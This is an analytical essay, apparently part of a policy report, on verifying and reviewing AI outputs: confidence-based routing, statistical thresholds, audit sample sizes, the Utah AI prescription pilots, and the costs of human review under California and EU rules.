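Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that AI often saves lawyers almost nothing once they have checked its work. Models can't distinguish true statements from false ones, and nobody can see how they produce their answers. Lawyers owe courts honesty and are responsible for everything they file, so the more work AI does for them, the more they have to verify by hand. This extra checking roughly cancels the savings. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis.

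In Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practising lawyer objects that Yuvaraj's paper offers no new empirical evidence. That is a fair objection to the claim that the effects cancel out, since testing it requires measuring time. The Dutch doctors who saved almost no time by editing AI drafts fit the paper's argument, but their replies were only about 54 words long.

For longer work, the time saved by using AI depends largely on whether checking a draft is quicker than starting from scratch. Suppose, using invented figures, that a legal memo takes five hours to research and write by hand. An AI drafts it in ten minutes and cites 15 cases, and the lawyer spends eight minutes reading the relevant part of each. This saves almost three hours, but the saving disappears if the lawyer then spends three hours searching for cases that the AI missed. Yuvaraj's argument is therefore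 strongest for work where omissions matter most.

Yuvaraj argues that automated checking doesn't remove the work of verification, because the checking system may have the same flaws as the original, according to the legal news site Above the Law. This is a good objection to using a model as the judge, given the evidence on shared errors. It is weaker against a lookup, which gives the lawyer a record to read. But a lookup saves only the time spent searching for cases that may not exist, and the lawyer still has to read the real ones.

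Williams links the paradox to the lack of measurements. Lawyers who don't know where a tool tends to fail must either check everything or accept a risk they can't estimate. If they knew that the tool misquoted one case in 500 but misstated one ruling in 20, they could spend their time checking the rulings.

### Who runs the tool?

A verification tool will catch far more errors if the company runs it on every output than if it leaves users to run it themselves, because most users have no reason to suspect an answer is wrong.

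*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 first-person accounts on Reddit of using AI for legal problems. A minority of users verified the advice by comparing several models, and some asked other Reddit users before acting on it. Far more didn't mention verification, though some of them may have checked without saying so. Comparing models is one of the weaker methods, since models can share the same mistake.

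Users may also lack access to the right database. Liu and colleagues note that no single free service holds every US ruling, while CanLII has nearly all Canadian judgments since 2001. The tenant would need to know that *Harper v. Lyle* was worth looking up, where to look, and how to interpret a missing record. A company that answers many legal questions could subscribe to a commercial database and look up every case automatically.

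Software can easily handle the volume. If a lookup takes six seconds, 5,000 outputs an hour require only about eight lookups running at once. Delay is a bigger problem. Six seconds is a noticeable wait in a chat, and a comparison that takes 15 steps could frustrate a user waiting at a screen, but it would fit within the day or two that a loan application spends in a queue.

Lawyers have to check in either case, because a green tick from the product would not satisfy New York's model rule. In April 2026, another US appeals court ruled on errors by a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. It warned that the risk of such errors remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies.

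## Which outputs should reach a person?

When reviewers are scarce, which outputs they read matters far more than how carefully they read them. The illustrative product generates 5,000 outputs an hour, 100 of them wrong, and three reviewers on duty can read at most 90 outputs in that time. A random 90 would include about two wrong outputs, while a perfect selection would include 90.

Routing means using rules to decide which outputs software releases and which it holds for a person. Some laws require a person to review certain outputs. Under California's SB 1120, for example, an insurer has to send every refusal on medical grounds to a clinician, even when the software's confidence score is high. Routing rules can only sort the outputs that no such law covers.

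Software can fix some errors without a person. If a lookup tool finds no record of *Harper v. Lyle*, the invented case in the tenant's answer, the product can have the model rewrite the answer without it and run the lookup again. A person needs to see the answer only if the new answer also fails. However, the model may replace the invented case with an error the tool can't detect, and the new answer would then pass.

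### Stakes, reversibility and confidence

The simplest rule routes outputs by how much harm an error could do. A company might hold every answer about drug doses for review and release every recipe. Nolla Health's acne app in Utah works similarly. Sunil reports that it treats only mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. Such a rule needs no estimate of whether the output is right, so it also holds errors that the model makes with complete confidence. But an output's topic is only a rough guide to the harm it could do. Advice to eat grapefruit for breakfast is harmless to most people but risky for someone taking certain heart drugs.

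Reversibility is about how much harm would remain after a later correction. A bank can undo a wrong refusal if the applicant complains, but it can rarely recover money it has sent to a fraudster. Reversible errors can often wait until someone requests a review, as long as someone will notice them.

A confidence score estimates how likely an output is to be right. It may come from the model that wrote the output or from a verification tool. If reviewers relied on this score alone, they would see many doubtful but low-stakes outputs, such as recipes, so it makes sense to consider the potential harm too. If $p$ is the chance that an output is wrong and $L$ is the harm that a later correction couldn't undo, reviewers should start with the outputs for which $p\times L$ is largest. For example, an answer about a drug dose with a 1% chance of being wrong and a harm of 1,000, in arbitrary units,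 has a product of 10. A recipe with a 30% chance of being wrong and a harm of 1 has a product of 0.3, so the drug answer goes first. Somebody has to choose the values of $L$, because data alone can't determine them.

### Setting the threshold

A company that routes by score has to decide how low a score must be before the software holds the output. It can work this out from labelled data (outputs that people have marked right or wrong) and from the number of outputs its reviewers can handle:

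1. Draw a random sample of recent outputs and have people label them without seeing the scores. At a 2% error rate, 5,000 outputs should include about 100 wrong ones.
2. Sort the sample by score.
3. Calculate what share of the traffic the reviewers can read without a growing queue.
4. Set the threshold so that this share of the sample falls below it.
5. Count the wrong outputs on each side of the threshold. If too many lie above it, hire more reviewers, find a better score or stop answering some kinds of question.
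6. Repeat the count on newly labelled outputs, because a threshold usually looks better on the sample used to choose it.

The table shows possible results of step 5 for the illustrative product. The distribution of wrong outputs is invented, and the staffing figures are based on an assumed two minutes per review.

| Share held | Held per hour | Wrong outputs held | Wrong outputs released unread | Error rate of unread outputs | Reviewers employed |
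|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 20 | 80 | 1.6% | 15 |
| 5% | 250 | 50 | 50 | 1.1% | 50 |
| 10% | 500 | 65 | 35 | 0.8% | 100 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 100 | 0 | None unread | 1,000 |

Each extra reviewer helps less than the one before. Raising the share of outputs reviewed from 1% to 5% takes 35 more employees and lets reviewers see 30 more errors an hour, while raising it from 10% to 20% takes 100 more employees and lets them see only 15 more. Reviewers will still miss some errors, but they should miss fewer than they would in unsorted traffic because errors are no longer rare. In the smallest queue, 40% of the outputs are wrong.

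A fixed score threshold sends reviewers more work whenever traffic rises or the questions get harder. The company could instead hold the 50 lowest-scoring outputs of each hour for review, but more of the doubtful outputs would then go out unread in hours with heavy traffic or hard questions.

### What the statistical methods guarantee

In machine learning, selective prediction means that a model answers when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains, in this case leaving the decision to a person. Coverage is the share of outputs that the software releases without human review, and selective risk is the error rate among them. If the software holds 10% of outputs for review in the example above, coverage is 90% and selective risk is 0.8%.

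A company can estimate an upper limit on selective risk, the error rate among outputs that score above its threshold, by checking a random sample of them. If it checks 1,000 and finds four errors, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such outputs are wrong. This assumes that future outputs resemble the sample and that the company chose the threshold before checking. If it tries twenty thresholds on the same data and keeps the best, that one may have looked good by luck, and the calculation has to allow for this.

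Conformal prediction usually produces a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one at least, say, 95% of the time. For a loan, the set might be "will repay", "will default" or both, and the lender could send every file with both answers to a person. But the guarantee is an average over all files. If half the files get both answers, those sets always contain the right one, so the single answers in the other half, which nobody reviews, could be wrong 10% of the time and the guarantee would still hold.

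Another conformal method suits routing better because it limits the share of wrong outputs that slip through. The company collects $n$ outputs that people have marked wrong and sorts them from the lowest score to the highest. It then finds the output at position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of wrong outputs it is willing to release and the brackets mean rounding up. From then on, it holds everything that scores no higher than that output. With 99 wrong outputs and an $\alpha$ of 10%, $k$ is 90. A new wrong output is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring low enough for the software to hold it.

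The method works even if the score is poor. It only requires exchangeability, which means that if the old and new wrong outputs were shuffled together, nothing about them would show which were new. A poor score does make the queue longer. If the model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, the company will have to hold about 90% of all outputs. Collecting 99 wrong outputs also takes work, since at a 2% error rate people have to check about 4,950 outputs to find them.

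All these guarantees lapse when the outputs change. The change can come from a new model, a reworded prompt, a different group of users, or applicants who learn what kind of file gets a confident score. The company therefore has to label fresh outputs regularly and set the threshold again.

### One routing rule, eight configurations

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much a routing rule can depend on details that seem unimportant. Yorke used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with topics that human coders had already assigned. The model sorted the questions in eight configurations, including one that left out the worked examples and another that asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

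All eight configurations matched the human coders at similar rates, between 68.2% and 70.3%. Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule to each that would send any output with a score below 0.99 to a person. In the default configuration, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs, and the rest matched the coders 83.6% of the time, up from 69.6% for all outputs. With step-by-step reasoning, it flagged only 0.9%, and accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 68.7%. These figures imply that the rule would have sent reviewers about 65% of the errors in the default configuration and fewer than 2% of the errors with step-by-step reasoning.

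Across the eight configurations, the share of outputs flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. In the illustrative product, that would mean holding between 45 and 2,050 outputs an hour, which would require between about 15 and 410 employees. A developer who added "think step by step" to the prompt could empty the review queue without making the product more accurate, and a manager might take the empty queue as a sign that the product had improved.

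Yorke warns that these scores are not validated measures of confidence. Each score is the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic at one chosen point in its text. When the model reasons first, that point may come before the final answer, so the score may have little to do with the answer. The study therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models more confident. Even in the default configuration, outputs with scores of at least 0.99 matched the coders only 83.6% of the time, so a company shouldn't read such a score as a 99% chance of being right. It has to compare its scores with its own labels for each configuration it uses.

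Routing by disagreement didn't solve the problem either. The eight configurations disagreed on 24.3% of the questions. If a person reviewed all of those, the default configuration's accuracy on the rest would be 79.0%. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same label but the human coders had chosen another, and these questions account for more than half of the default configuration's errors. Some labels counted as errors may not be wrong. In 2006, for example, an MP asked about an underfunded refuge for women facing violence. The coders and five configurations filed the question under law and crime, while three configurations chose social welfare, which is also reasonable.

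The experiment covered one task and one model, and no reviewers took part, so the numbers won't carry over to other products. Official guidance gives companies little help in choosing their own numbers. Yorke read 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that they call for testing and human review but mostly let organisations pick the measures and thresholds. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set thresholds before testing but doesn't specify them. A UK testing framework gives an example pass mark, under which reviewers must find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The illustrative product could meet that while producing almost 1,000 unacceptable outputs an hour.

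### Why confident errors get through

A score can flag an error only if the model or tool that produces the score detects something doubtful in the output. A model trained on thousands of web pages that state an outdated rule will repeat it as confidently as a current one. In the tenant's answer, the doubled deposit may well score higher than the correct rule about wear and tear.

Hiring more people to read low-scoring outputs does little to catch errors that score as well as correct outputs. Suppose that 40 of the illustrative product's 100 wrong outputs an hour have the same spread of scores as the correct ones. If the software holds the lowest-scoring 10% of outputs for review, it will hold about four of these 40. To hold half of them, it would have to hold half of all outputs.

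Other checks can catch some of the errors that a model makes with high confidence. A rule based on stakes sends an output to review whatever its confidence score, and a lookup uses evidence the model doesn't have. A random audit won't catch many of these errors, but it is the best way to estimate how many there are, because it is as likely to sample a high-confidence error as a low-confidence one.

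### How many outputs should an audit check?

Suppose auditors check $n$ randomly chosen outputs and find no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. The company can rule out an error rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence once that chance is 5% or less, which means

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For an error rate of 1%, the answer is 299 outputs. For small error rates, dividing 3 by $p$ gives nearly the same number.

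| Error rate to rule out | Outputs to check | If auditors catch only 60% of errors | Hours of reading with perfect auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 | 2 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 49,928 | 999 |

The formula doesn't include traffic volume, because each output in the sample has the same chance of being wrong whether it comes from 120,000 outputs or 120 million. Volume matters only when the sample is a large part of the total. If the product had released only 1,000 outputs, a sample of about 260 would be enough to rule out a 1% error rate.

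Auditors' mistakes matter more. If auditors catch only 60% of errors, they will find errors in about 0.6% of outputs when the true rate is 1%, so they need 498 clean outputs instead of 299. A company can measure how many errors its auditors catch by planting some. False alarms inflate the apparent error rate. At a false alarm rate of 5%, auditors would flag about 15 of 299 correct outputs, so a second person has to confirm each apparent error before it counts.

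The illustrative product would almost certainly fail the 1% test. With 2% of its outputs wrong, a sample of 299 would contain about six errors, and the chance of finding none is about one in 400. A product with an error rate below 1% could still fail by chance, so a company may want to allow one error in the sample, which requires checking 473 outputs.

A clean overall sample also reveals little about small groups. If 1% of users write in Vietnamese, only about three of the 299 outputs will be theirs. The auditors would need 299 outputs in Vietnamese to rule out a 1% error rate for those users.

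An audit measures how often errors occur but doesn't stop individual errors from reaching users. Even if auditors found no errors in a sample of 299 outputs, the illustrative product could be sending out almost 1,200 wrong outputs a day, and the auditors wouldn't know which ones. The audit helps users only if the company acts on the result, for example by holding more outputs for review or withdrawing a faulty model.

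### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Nolla Health's pilot in Utah uses measurements like these to reduce human review in steps. Adults scan their faces with the company's app and fill in a questionnaire, and the AI decides whether to prescribe an acne treatment. It can select only from preapproved topical treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). This restriction limited the stakes before anyone decided how much to review.

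In a Utah program for AI-powered prescriptions, physicians review prescriptions before they are issued for the first 100 patients, afterward for patients up to the 500th, and then only in a sample, but accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one approving physician, daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), quoting the company, describes two physicians who approve each prescription independently, then reviews at least weekly, then a monthly sample of 10%. It also says that a physician reviews every case with a side effect or an escalation to a doctor. This is sensible because a random sample would miss most of them.

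The stages last at least four and eight weeks respectively. To advance, Nolla must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract for the pilot, also lets state-vetted outside auditors examine anonymised data. It says the state is not endorsing the technology. Utah also cannot waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the app is a medical device that needs federal approval.

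### What evidence should allow or reverse each step?

By the audit formula, 100 patients without a serious adverse event rule out a rate of about 3% or more, and 500 rule out about 0.6%. Samples of that size may be enough for a skin cream, but they would be weak evidence for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand. To rule out that rate, Nolla would need 2,995 patients without such an event. Four weeks may also be too short for some side effects to appear.

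Whether a company meets an agreement target depends on how the state counts agreement. Doctronic, the company behind Utah's earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions, published results for its first five months in May 2026. Its AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a blog post about the same pilot, reports that at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of them. The figures may differ because the first counts each physician's opinion separately, while the second requires only one of the two to agree. Under a 95% target like Nolla's, Doctronic could advance with the second figure but not the first.

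Automation bias can also inflate agreement, so a better test would have physicians choose a treatment from the patient's photographs and answers before they see the AI's choice. Nolla says clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations before the pilot, so the state will learn little from a similar result unless it uses a stricter test.

The strength of the evidence also depends on what is counted. Stanford describes the first stage of Doctronic's pilot as covering 250 patients. Since the pilot includes 192 drugs, many of them would come up only once or twice. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the figure as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would be much stronger evidence.

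A routing rule can also send too many cases to a person. Doctronic's AI passed 28% of cases to a physician, and Marginal Revolution reports that physicians considered 31% of those referrals, or about 9% of all cases, overly cautious. That rate is reasonable for a new system, but it is a reason to adjust the threshold later.

These results come from a small sample and from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Nolla's pilot began only in October 2026, and no results seem to be public yet.

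Nolla's published conditions cover when review can be reduced, but it is less clear what would bring full review back. One serious adverse event should probably be enough, at least until someone has found the cause. So should a change of model, because the earlier agreement figures describe a system that patients no longer use. For gradual decline, the state could set a limit on disagreements in the monthly sample. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, and physicians check 100 and normally dispute four. If eight disputes trigger a return to full review, there will be a needless return about one month in twenty. But if the true rate doubles to 8%, the sample will reach eight disputes in the first month only slightly more than half the time. In that month, the AI will have issued about 80 prescriptions that a physician would have disputed.

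## What does each approach cost, and who pays?

If each hour on duty costs $30, reading every output of the illustrative product costs about $1.18 a query, or $51 million a year. Reviewing only the refusals that applicants contest costs about 6 cents a query, or $2.6 million a year.

The first figure is the hourly cost of 196 reviewers, $5,880, divided by 5,000 queries. Reviewing contested refusals takes only ten reviewer-hours each hour, which costs $300. That is 6 cents per query when spread over all 5,000, but each half-hour review costs $15.

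### What reviewers earn

An employee costs about $51,500 a year at $30 for each hour on duty. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives mean pay of $46,590 for customer service representatives, whose work is perhaps the closest to a content moderator's. That leaves less than $5,000 for benefits, managers and offices, so $30 is a low estimate even for reviewers with no special training.

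Many review laws require a more expensive reviewer. Registered nurses averaged $101,420 a year. For lawyers, the table uses an assumed $150 an hour, which is within the $115 to $200 range that language models generated for legal staff in *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The table uses the same reading times for all reviewers and excludes benefits.

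| Reviewer | Pay | Reading every output, per query | Reading every output, per year | Review on request, per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate | $30 an hour | $1.18 | $51 million | 6 cents |
| Customer service representative | $46,590 a year | $1.06 | $47 million | 5 cents |
| Claims adjuster or examiner | $80,470 a year | $1.84 | $80 million | 9 cents |
| Registered nurse | $101,420 a year | $2.32 | $101 million | 12 cents |
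| Lawyer | $150 an hour | $5.88 | $258 million | 30 cents |

Checking answers with software is much cheaper than having a person read them. Suppose generating an answer costs one cent and having a second model check it costs two cents. These prices are invented, since real ones depend on the model and the length of the text. A person reading the answer at the assumed rate would cost about 40 times as much as both models together.

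### When does review pay for itself?

Review pays for itself when the losses it prevents exceed its cost:

$$e\,h\,L>c$$

Here $e$ is the error rate, $h$ is the reviewers' hit rate, $L$ is the average loss from an error and $c$ is the cost of reviewing one output. With an error rate of 2% and a hit rate of 60%, reviewers catch 12 errors in every 1,000 outputs. Reviewing those outputs costs $1,176, so review saves money only if the average loss from an error is more than $98. A ruined dinner probably doesn't cost that much, but a wrongly refused loan easily could.

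The break-even loss rises as the AI improves. If only 0.5% of outputs were wrong and reviewers still caught 60% of the errors, each error would have to cost more than $392 to justify review. The break-even loss also rises if reviewers catch fewer errors. At the original error rate, it would be $176 if they caught only a third, as the doctors in Biro's simulation did.

False alarms and delay add to the cost:

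$$e\,h\,L>c+(1-e)\,f\,F+d$$

In this version, $f$ is the false alarm rate, $F$ is the loss from each false alarm and $d$ is the cost of delaying one output. Suppose reviewers wrongly hold 5% of correct answers, and each false alarm costs a user $5. This raises the break-even loss from $98 to about $118. If users also value their time at $20 an hour, a two-minute wait costs each of them 67 cents, and the break-even loss rises to $174.

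In the applicant-scoring version, reviewers who reversed every decision they flagged would overturn about four correct decisions for each wrong one they fixed. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, review would lose money no matter how much each mistake cost.

### The last errors cost the most

The $98 is an average, and the figure varies widely between outputs. The table shows costs for the routing example from the previous section, in which software sends the lowest-scoring outputs to reviewers. These costs are based on the assumption that reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the outputs they check.

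| Share of outputs read | Wages per hour | Errors caught per hour | Cost of each additional error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $90 | 12 | $8 |
| 5% | $294 | 30 | $11 |
| 10% | $588 | 39 | $33 |
| 20% | $1,176 | 48 | $65 |
| 100% | $5,880 | 60 | $392 |

If each error costs $100, reading every output roughly breaks even. But the company would do much better to read only the lowest-scoring fifth and release the rest unread, because reading the other four-fifths costs $4,704 an hour and would catch only 12 errors.

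Review on request costs little in total, but each corrected error can be expensive. If reviewers reversed 46% of contested refusals, about the reversal rate for complaints to TikTok, each reversal would cost about $33. But if only 2% of contested refusals were wrong and reviewers caught 60% of those, each correction would cost $1,250. This calculation leaves out the value applicants may place on being heard.

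### Costs outside the wage bill

When a person reads every answer for two minutes, users spend as much time waiting as reviewers spend reading, about 1.5 million hours a year. The company loses little money from this delay. Suppose each subscriber pays $20 and asks 100 questions a month, so each question brings in 20 cents. If the delay drove away one subscriber in ten, the company would lose about 2 cents for each question it used to answer, while each remaining user would lose 67 cents' worth of time per question.

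Reading every output also exposes 120,000 exchanges a day to staff, including questions about illnesses and debts. Review on request exposes 480 files a day, all from people who asked for a review. Protecting such data takes staff too. California's State Controller's Office expected to need five to seven information security employees to start complying with AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025).

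Keeping records can be another large expense. The Judicial Council of California's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan), as amended July 17, 2025* (2025), a letter from the state courts' policymaking body, objects that courts would have to keep the information behind each automated decision for the life of the tool plus ten years, compared with their norm of three years. The council also expected to pay vendors to update the courts' case management systems and thought full implementation would take five years.

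Reviewers bear the strain of monotonous reading, and employers pay to replace those who leave because of it. If half of the 1,000 reviewers left each year and replacing each one cost $5,000 (both figures are invented), turnover would cost $2.5 million a year, nearly as much as the wage bill for review on request. Giving reviewers the rotation that airport screeners had would triple their wage bill to about $154 million, though the value of their other work would offset part of that.

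Missed errors may cost more than any of these. The 40 errors an hour that reviewers miss would cost $34 million a year at $98 each. Users bear most of that cost unless the company compensates them.

Sometimes the person who bears the loss did not choose the product. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, describes a worker who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente. Her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. If her employer acts on a bad score, she could lose pay or her job, while the software company may never hear about it.

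### Moving the work to users

A company can save money by leaving users to check the outputs that a verification tool flags. In the hypothetical case where the tool flags 325 outputs an hour, having reviewers read them would cost the company about $380 an hour, or $3.3 million a year. The company could avoid that cost by releasing the outputs with a warning to check the answer. If users spent five minutes checking each one, an hour's flagged outputs would take them 27 hours in total. At $30 an hour, that time would be worth $7.1 million a year, more than twice what the company would save, because users take longer than a trained reviewer.

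Users who ignore the warning save time but risk acting on a wrong answer. The warning may also make it easier for the company to blame them.

| Approach | Company | Reviewers | Users and applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every output | $51 million a year in wages | Monotonous work and blame for missed errors | A two-minute wait and 40 missed errors an hour |
| Read the lowest-scoring 10% | $5.2 million a year in wages | The same, with more errors to find | A wait for one output in ten and 61 missed errors an hour |
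| Review on request | $2.6 million a year in wages | Difficult cases | The effort of objecting, and errors that nobody contests |
| Flag outputs and warn users | $0.9 million a year, at two cents a check | None | Time spent checking, and errors they don't find |

### What official estimates count

Official cost estimates mostly cover setting up a compliance system. Few show what it would cost to review a given number of decisions.

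California's AB 1018 would let people appeal automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. In September 2025, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported that state agencies using such systems might together spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that local agencies might spend a similar amount. The estimates cover notices, corrections, appeals, audits, training, records and state enforcement, but not costs to private companies.

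The individual estimates vary widely. The State Controller's Office expected to spend about $1.4 million a year at first and $761,000 later. UC Health, the University of California's hospital system, expected $42 million in one-off costs and $24 million a year afterwards. The state's health and human services agency estimated between the low millions and the low tens of millions a year, saying the cost would depend partly on appeals processes that nobody had designed yet.

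The Judicial Council of California estimated that complying would cost the courts $200 million to $300 million a year. Abandoning the tools and doing the work by hand would cost $120 million to more than $200 million. On these figures, working by hand could be cheaper, though the council warned that defendants would wait longer in jail for hearings and bail decisions. The council was asking for an exemption, so it had a reason to estimate high.

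These figures are for a broader version of the bill than the current one. According to *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) by OCBC, an Orange County business group, amendments in August 2026 removed the impact assessments and outside audits. People could appeal only after an adverse outcome. The bill was still awaiting a Senate vote on 30 August, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026).

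Opponents used the state's figures to argue that businesses would also face high costs. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2025) warned of nearly $80 million in costs at four state bodies and billions for businesses. The $80 million appears to combine one-off and yearly costs, since UC Health's two figures alone come to $66 million. AEI estimated that most companies would spend $2 million to $6 million each over ten years. It used four language models to estimate the hours of work, and the resulting ten-year totals ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million. AEI acknowledged that its estimates were rough.

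*Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the part of California's privacy rules on automated decisions would cost a business $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year. The estimate is based on four to six hours of work a day for 60 days, at a software developer's rate of $91.14 an hour. That may be reasonable for building notices and request forms, but the illustrative lender would spend at least 80 times as much each year reviewing contested refusals.

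California later narrowed the rules, which cut the cost of the automated-decision part by 83%, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the final cost of the whole package, including cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, at $4.8 billion over ten years. It lists the costs businesses will pass on to individuals as unknown.

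The EU's estimates also don't account for volume. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) multiplied minutes of staff time by €32 an hour for an AI system worth €170,000. It counted a system worth €340,000 as two systems, so the estimated cost rises with the price of the software and not with the number of people it scores. DataGuidance reports the study's total as about €30,000 a year for an average product, including human oversight.

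The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* lists lower recurring costs of €5,000 to €8,000 for each AI system. At €32 an hour, €8,000 buys 250 hours of work, or about a fiftieth of a second for each output the illustrative product generates in a year. The estimate makes sense only if overseers monitor the system rather than read every output.

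Lawmakers have even less information about some newer rules. In *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), the Senate Committee on Appropriations reviewed California's law on automated discipline and dismissal. It expected state administration to cost millions of dollars a year and put the cost of a day in court at about $10,500. It gave no figure for employers, who have to pay the people who check the decisions.

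### Small firms

Small firms pay more per query because their reviewers spend more time waiting for work. A product with 50 queries an hour needs three reviewers on duty to keep the queue short, which costs $1.80 a query. A product with five queries an hour needs only one, who costs $6 a query and is idle for 50 minutes of every hour. The firm could reduce this cost by giving the reviewer other work or answering only during office hours.

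Fixed costs are also a greater burden for small firms. In the EU, much of the argument has been about quality management systems, the documented procedures that providers of high-risk AI must have. CEPS (2021), a think tank that worked on the Commission's study, estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. A company that already has one avoids most of this. Commission staff left these costs out of their own estimate because they thought most AI companies already had such systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That assumption seems least likely to hold for start-ups.

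The European Commission still decided against exempting small firms, because a small software company can affect millions of people (*Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report*, 2021). For example, a company with a dozen employees could run the illustrative product, which would produce 2,400 wrong outputs a day.

### Is high cost an objection to the law?

When errors do little harm, the high cost of review is a good reason to oppose a law requiring it. Having a person read every AI-generated recipe would cost far more than it saved. When errors do serious harm, the cost may be a reason not to sell the product for that use.

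Suppose 2% of the product's answers about drug doses are wrong, and each wrong answer causes $2,000 of harm on average. That is an average of $40 of harm per query, and the product earns 20 cents per query. Review by a nurse could prevent $24 of that harm and would cost $2.32. The company can't pay for review out of 20 cents, but without it users bear the whole $40. Even with review, $16 of harm remains. Unless the correct answers are worth more than that to users, the company should refuse questions about doses, which would cost it only 20 cents each.

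Opponents of review laws reply that people may lose useful services. AEI gives the example of a community bank that uses automated scoring to lend to underserved people. If compliance cost $3 million, the bank might abandon the scoring and lend to fewer of them. According to California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses, lenders also told the legislature that appeals would require a type of manual assessment the mortgage industry has not regularly used for nearly thirty years.

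The lenders' objection is stronger for small loans than for mortgages. If a manual assessment took ten hours at a claims examiner's pay, it would cost about $470. That is too much for a store card but little compared with a mortgage, and the lender would pay it only when someone appealed. A lender that can no longer assess a mortgage by hand will also struggle to notice when its software is wrong.

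AEI's objection depends on what people would use instead of the unreviewed product. If people with a question about a drug dose would otherwise guess, and guess wrong 5% of the time, the product would prevent $60 of harm per query, and a law that drove it off the market would leave them worse off. If they would otherwise ask a pharmacist who is almost never wrong, the law would protect them.
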